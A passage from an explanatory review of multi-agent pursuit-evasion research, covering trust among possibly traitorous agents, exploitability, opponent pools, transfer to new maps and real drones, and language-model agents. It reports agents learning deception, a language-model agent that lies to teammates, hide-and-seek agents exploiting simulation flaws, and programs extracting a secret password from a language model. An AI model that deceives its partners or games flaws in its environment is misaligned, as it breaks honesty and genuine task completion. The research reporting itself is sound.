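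The bonus also had little effect on who won. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where red scores 10 for killing the general and −10 for losing him to blue. Red didn't learn to be deceptive without the bonus, but the green player became deceptive despite never receiving one. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to act like a green player, so green had to stop acting like one to escape blue's attacks. If so, a deceiver can make a neutral player's behaviour less informative too.

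A blue soldier that can't be sure who is on its team may lead red to the general if it trusts everyone, but it can't move him without trusting someone. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats each partner's loyalty as a hidden type. Agents update their beliefs about that type as they play, and cooperate more closely with partners they have identified as allies.

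Identifying a traitor may not be enough if the team needs every member. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four language-model agents can catch a stag only if they all hunt it. One is programmed to promise to hunt the stag and then hunt a hare, which earns it 3 points while the others get nothing. In one recorded game, an honest agent correctly predicted that the traitor would do this again, and stopped hunting the stag too. Four pursuers that must block all four sides of an evader would have the same problem.

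### How much trust is worth

A model in *Complexity synchronization as a diagnostic and control principle for adaptive systems* (2026) illustrates the benefit of trust. Two pursuers chase an evader that is twice as fast, and each works out two headings the evader might take. Without trust, each pursuer picks one at random. With trust, a pursuer takes the heading its partner hasn't chosen, so the pair covers both.

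Suppose one of the two headings is correct. Two pursuers that choose independently cover it 75% of the time, and two that trust each other always cover it. Now suppose the partner may be a traitor that knows the correct heading, claims to be covering it and does nothing. The table gives the chance that a pursuer covers the correct heading.

| The pursuer's response | Honest partner | Traitor |
|---|---|---|
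| Trust the message | 100% | 0% |
| Ignore it and choose at random | 75% | 50% |
| Check the partner first | 90% | 40% |

The last row assumes that checking always exposes a traitor but causes a delay that lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. After exposing a traitor, the pursuer chooses at random, because a traitor that expects a check might name either heading. Trust is then best if the probability that the partner is honest is above 80%, checking is best if it is between 40% and 80%, and ignoring the message is best if it is below 40%.

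Messages also matter much more in some tasks than in others. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), agents that received no messages in a navigation task reached only 3.6% of their destinations, because the messages told them where to go. In a search task, agents found 20.7% of the targets without messages and 26.8% with them. A team that suspects a liar would therefore lose much less by ignoring its messages in the search task than in the navigation task.

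Most experiments measure only part of this trade-off. In *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), agents that trusted a false claim wasted about 900 actions per run because of it, while agents that distrusted the source wasted none. The claim was always false, so the test couldn't show what agents lose by distrusting a source that is right. Mitchell and colleagues measure that loss by running their filters on honest teams.

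The effect of response time is harder to see in these results because Ullah and colleagues paused the game while the models generated their answers. The stronger model took a median of 5.7 seconds to answer, and the cheap one took 2.0. Without the pause, a commander would have had time for about seven decisions in a 40-second game with the stronger model and about 20 with the cheap one.

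## Do learned strategies survive new opponents, new maps and real machines?

Xue and colleagues' message filter protected a team from the lying agent it had trained against, but worked much less well once that agent could resume learning. Any learned strategy can fail like this when conditions differ from those in training. A pursuer that wins 95% of its training games, which are usually simulated, may win fewer against new evaders, on new maps or on real robots.

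### Learning in circles

Suppose three exits, A, B and C, lie in clockwise order on a one-way ring road. A pursuer waits at one exit and can drive only clockwise. An evader in the middle picks an exit and runs to it. The pursuer always catches the evader at the exit where it is waiting, catches it half the time at the next exit clockwise, and never catches it at the one after that. The table gives the evader's chance of escape.

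| Pursuer waits at | Evader runs to A | Evader runs to B | Evader runs to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 0% |

If the pursuer always waits at A, the evader learns to run to C. The pursuer then learns to wait at C, so the evader switches to B. The pursuer follows it to B, the evader switches to A, and the pursuer goes back to waiting at A. Neither side has improved, even though every change was the best possible answer to the opponent's latest habit and the pursuer's success rate was 100% after each of its own changes.

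The pursuer has also lost its earlier ability to catch an evader that runs to C. Neural networks lose old skills easily because new training changes the connections that stored them, and the current games don't reward the pursuer for keeping this one.

### Exploitability

A better test than the win rate is how much a policy would lose to an opponent that knew it and responded as well as possible. Let u(π, σ) be the chance of escape when the pursuer uses policy π and the evader uses σ, and let v be the chance of escape at equilibrium. The pursuer's exploitability is

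max over σ of u(π, σ) − v

At the equilibrium of the ring-road game, both players choose an exit at random and the evader escapes half the time, so v is 0.5. A pursuer that always waits at A has an exploitability of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it waits at A half the time and at C the other half, the evader does best by running to B and escapes 75% of the time, so the exploitability is 0.25. If the pursuer chooses among all three exits at random, its exploitability is zero.

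In larger games, researchers can't check every possible evader, so they usually freeze the pursuers and train a new evader to beat them. In *R2PS*, Lu and colleagues did this with pursuers that could see only two steps along a city map. On a map of Times Square, these pursuers caught an evader that played from the table of exact D values in 95% of games, but caught the specially trained evader in only 27%. Around the Sydney Opera House, the rates were 95% and 31%. The exact evader plays optimally against pursuers that can see everything, so it probably makes little use of the blind spots of pursuers with limited sight.

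A trained opponent may also miss weaknesses, so this test gives only a minimum for exploitability.

### Pools of past opponents

PSRO, the method that Lu and colleagues used for comparison, guards against forgetting by keeping old opponents in a pool:

1. Start a pool for each side with one policy.
2. Play every pursuer policy against every evader policy and put the results in a table.
3. Find the equilibrium of that table, which is usually a mixture of the policies in each pool.
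4. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat from step 2 until new policies no longer do better than the old ones.

Suppose the ring-road pools contain pursuers that wait at A or C and evaders that run to B or C. At the equilibrium of this smaller game, the evader runs to B two thirds of the time and escapes in 67% of games. A new pursuer that waits at B would cut this to 17%, so it joins the pool. The best new evader then runs to A. Once both pools cover all three exits, both sides choose at random at equilibrium, and no new policy can improve on this.

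City maps allow far more than three strategies, and a pool can leave large gaps if training stops early. After ten rounds of PSRO on the test maps themselves, Lu and colleagues' comparison pursuers caught a stationary evader in at least 93% of games on every map. But they caught the exact evader in 16% of games on the Times Square map and in none on a map of the Hollywood Walk of Fame, even when both sides moved at the same time.

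### Training across many maps

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, avoid the cycle by training pursuers against an evader that already plays an equilibrium strategy. This evader has few habits to exploit, so the pursuers have to learn to play well in general. Training on many maps also stops them from memorising routes that work on only one.

The researchers turned 76 artificial maps into 152 graphs, half with about 100 points and half with about 500. They calculated the exact D values for each graph, which gave them exact policies for both sides. Two learning pursuers then played against the exact evader on a randomly chosen graph, with every player visible. Their network learned by minimising

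J − β log π(a\*)

where J is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, a\* is the move the exact pursuers would make, π(a\*) is the probability the network gives to that move, and β is 0.1. The second term steers the network towards the exact pursuers' moves. Without it, learning was slower, because pursuers that start out playing badly rarely catch such a good evader.

The researchers trained the pursuers for 30,000 games, then tested them on ten unseen maps with no further training. To win, a pursuer had to get next to the evader within 128 steps. The exact pursuers win every game on all ten maps, so the learned pursuers could have avoided every failure in the table below. Its last three columns show how often the learned pursuers caught each of three evaders.

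| Map | Shortest-route pursuers against exact evader | Evader trained the same way | Exact evader | Evader trained to beat them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-by-10 grid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scotland Yard | 17% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Times Square | 14% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Sydney Opera House | 13% | 100% | 74% | 80% |
| Sagrada Família | 4% | 100% | 66% | 76% |
| The Bund | 13% | 100% | 60% | 56% |

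The learned pursuers did far better than pursuers that took the shortest route to the evader, so much of their skill carried over to new maps. But the grid is a poor test of this, because the shortest-route pursuers also won every game on it. On the Bund map, the learned pursuers' success rate ranged from 56% to 100%, depending only on which evader they faced.

On the Sagrada Família map, the evader trained to beat the pursuers escaped less often than the exact evader. A best response would have escaped at least as often, so the training had not found one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such opponents are hard to train.

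Performance on new maps also depends on the network's input. For each point on the map, the network receives the length of the shortest route to every player. It did much worse on new maps when the researchers instead gave it coordinates and markers for the players' positions. Unlike a coordinate, a distance of three steps means the same thing on any map.

Lu and colleagues also changed the capture rule after training, so that both pursuers had to be next to the evader. The learned pursuers kept 40–94% of their wins, but the exact pursuers kept only 2–29%, because their policy was exact only for the old rule. A learned policy can therefore be more robust than an exact one when the rules change, though the researchers could also have recalculated the exact policy for the new rule.

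### Pursuers that don't know which evader they face

Pursuers can struggle against an unfamiliar evader even on a familiar map, as Kalanther and colleagues found when they tested two drones using policies trained against a different evader. Even the pair trained against the advanced evader rarely caught the basic one, so pursuers trained later were not better in general.

The pursuers' main difficulty was keeping an unfamiliar evader in view. The pair trained against the basic evader spotted the advanced one in 68% of games, not far below the 83% for the pair trained against the advanced evader. But the first pair had the advanced evader in view only 7.6% of the time, compared with 41% for the second.

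The study calls its method "evader-agnostic" because the pursuers don't know in advance where the evader starts, where it is going or which policy it follows. It is always one of the two evaders from training, however. (Pursuers that join unfamiliar team-mates face a similar problem with their partners.)

### Hide-and-seek

Two sides that learn by playing each other can keep developing new strategies instead of cycling through old ones. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, hiders and seekers trained against each other in a simulated playground with walls, boxes and ramps. According to *AgentGarten* (2026), which revisits the experiment, the hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million games, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get into them after another 75 million. The agents also learned defences against these tactics.

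Other tactics exploited flaws in the simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the first playground had no boundaries, so the hiders could run away forever and always won. After the researchers fixed this, the seekers eventually learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, jump from the ramp onto the box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. This worked in the game as programmed but would not work with real boxes.

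New tactics are better evidence of progress than a high win rate, but they don't prove that the latest agents could beat all the earlier ones. To check that, researchers would have to save agents throughout training and play them against each other.

### From simulation to a real drone

*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* trains a pursuing drone with a net against an evading drone of equal ability. The two learned together in simulation, in about an hour and a half on one computer. The pursuer first learned to catch an evader that could barely fly. Its reward then collapsed as the evader improved, and recovered when the pursuer found a new way to catch it. This cycle repeated several times.

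The paper's own tests suggest that the drones were not approaching an equilibrium, although it presents the eventual levelling-off of the rewards as a sign that they were. The table gives catch rates over 10,000 simulated games per pairing, in a 40 by 40 by 14 metre arena. The scripted evader moves away from the pursuer and the walls.

| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Scripted evader | Learned evader |
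|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the evader | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Uses an improved missile-guidance rule | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

At an equilibrium between strictly opposed players, the pursuer would do at least as well against any other evader as against the equilibrium one. This pursuer did 46 percentage points worse against an evader that simply hovered in place, so the evader would have escaped much more often by hovering than by using any manoeuvre it had learned. The penalties for crashing mean the players are not strictly opposed, but they probably don't explain such a large gap.

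The paper suggests that the pursuer had rarely met a stationary evader in training and expected it to flee at any moment. The pursuer also had no memory, so it couldn't tell that the evader had been still for some time. Separate agents trained in a smaller arena (8 by 8 by 5 metres) had less of this problem, and their pursuer caught a hovering evader in 90.7% of games.

The researchers then ran the small-arena pursuer on a real drone, without further training. A computer on the ground still simulated the evader, and the researchers identified catches from the flight logs. The pursuer flew for 28 seconds without crashing or leaving the arena and caught the evader seven times.

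That is one catch every four seconds, close to the simulated average of 3.8 seconds. But one flight is far too little to establish a success rate or to measure how much performance was lost between simulation and reality. Over each hundredth of a second, the real drone's position typically differed from the simulator's prediction by only about 9 millimetres horizontally and 3 millimetres vertically.

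The flight also left out much of the difficulty of a real interception. Cameras around the arena tracked the pursuer 200 times a second, and the computer knew exactly where the simulated evader was. A drone in the open would have to find and track its target itself. The flight is good evidence that the learned flying skills work on a real drone, but weak evidence that the drone could catch a real intruder.

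### Language-model agents

Evidence on language models in pursuit and hide-and-seek games is limited. The few studies from 2025 and 2026 give the model very different roles, and several use models much weaker than the best available in late 2026.

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o write programs that control the pursuer or the evader in Isaacs's homicidal chauffeur game. One version of their method improved a single program per side against the latest opponent. Another kept an archive of varied programs and replaced a program only with a better one of a similar kind. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs per side in each version.

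Only the archive version produced both a strong pursuer and a strong evader, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The version without an archive produced the highest-rated evader. Even when the model received no scores for its programs, it wrote strong pursuers, though its evaders were weaker. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model could already draw on many suitable methods from textbooks and published code.

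They also tested the method on a less familiar game, in which programs try to get a secret password out of a language model. Feedback made a big difference there, as programs developed without it never beat the fifth or sixth level of defence, while the other versions had median success rates of 60–100% on those levels. Much of the pursuers' strength therefore seems to come from the model's prior knowledge of the chase.

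*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen language models that chose the moves themselves in five group tasks, including cornering a faster evader on a grid. Each agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it and could send short messages to nearby agents. Across the five tasks, the agents' movements predicted success better than the content of their messages. Messages helped to predict what an agent would do next, but apparently did little to help the group succeed. Ruan and colleagues also saw agents crowd together and block one another, or form small groups that shared nothing with the rest.

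Language models can also assign roles and leave movement to ordinary control software. Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, tested this with four pursuers defending a region against up to four evaders. A lone pursuer could remove an evader but was then out of the game too, while two pursuers together could capture one without a loss. Of the five language models in the final comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher capture rate than a simple rule-based planner, and the other four had lower rates.

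The same model planned for both sides, so these results don't separate good defence from poor attack. Acharya and colleagues could separate the two by testing every model's defence against every model's attack.

*AgentGarten* tested a pretrained model on one-against-one hide-and-seek, in which the hider prepares the scene before the seeker takes over. The model saw only images and acted by writing short programs. After every five games, each side wrote down lessons for later games. The hiders built a shelter within 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall within 50.

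As *AgentGarten* stresses, these numbers can't be compared directly with the millions of games in 2019. The earlier agents began with no knowledge, whereas the pretrained model's training data already included information about ramps and walls, and may well have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. *AgentGarten* describes one recorded run and gives no win rates for hide-and-seek, so it doesn't show that the written lessons made either side more successful.

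*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tests exploitability directly with a very simple form of hide-and-seek. A language model picks a hiding place each round, and the seeker searches the place the model is most likely to have chosen. A hider that chooses at random among n places wins (n − 1)/n of the rounds, about 85% in this experiment. If it picks its most common place 40% of the time, it wins only 60%. More generally, the paper finds that base models, which have only had their initial training on text, are better at being random than models trained further to be helpful and safe. A very capable model can therefore still be easy for an opponent to predict.

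### How far the results reach

In a simple game, researchers can change one rule and see what happens. Shortest-route pursuers on the 10-by-10 grid caught the exact evader in every game when both sides moved at the same time, but never caught it in Lu and colleagues' later tests, where the evader knew the pursuers' next move. Researchers can also calculate the best possible result in a small game, so we know that a 60% success rate on the Bund map is 40 points below it. Nobody can calculate the best possible result for a company's software agents or a real police chase.

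Exact solutions soon become impractical as teams grow. On a map with 200 points, two pursuers and an evader have 8 million possible arrangements. Three pursuers raise the number to 1.6 billion, and six raise it to more than 10¹⁶. To train a team of six, Lu and colleagues had to treat it as three pairs and give up the guarantee of an optimal solution.

Scripted evaders are a more serious limitation because a team can simply learn to exploit their weaknesses, but researchers can avoid using them. Training against a learning opponent doesn't fully solve the problem, as the hovering drone shows. A convincing test needs several kinds of opponent, including very simple ones and at least one trained specifically to beat the finished policy.

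Strict opposition also limits the results. When one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same result, and a player can safely combine its part of one equilibrium with an opponent's part of another. Equilibrium Policy Generalization relies on this. Partners can't safely mix equilibria in this way. In the example of two pursuers and two exits, both pursuers went west because they followed different conventions. Many situations outside these games involve partly shared interests, such as negotiations in which both sides lose if they can't agree. There, low exploitability is not enough, because a player also has to work out which equilibrium the others expect.

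Specific capture rates and speed thresholds are therefore unlikely to carry over to other settings, but the ways in which learning fails probably will. Pursuers on city maps, interceptor drones and message filters have little in common, yet all did much worse when an opponent behaved in a way that was absent from their training.
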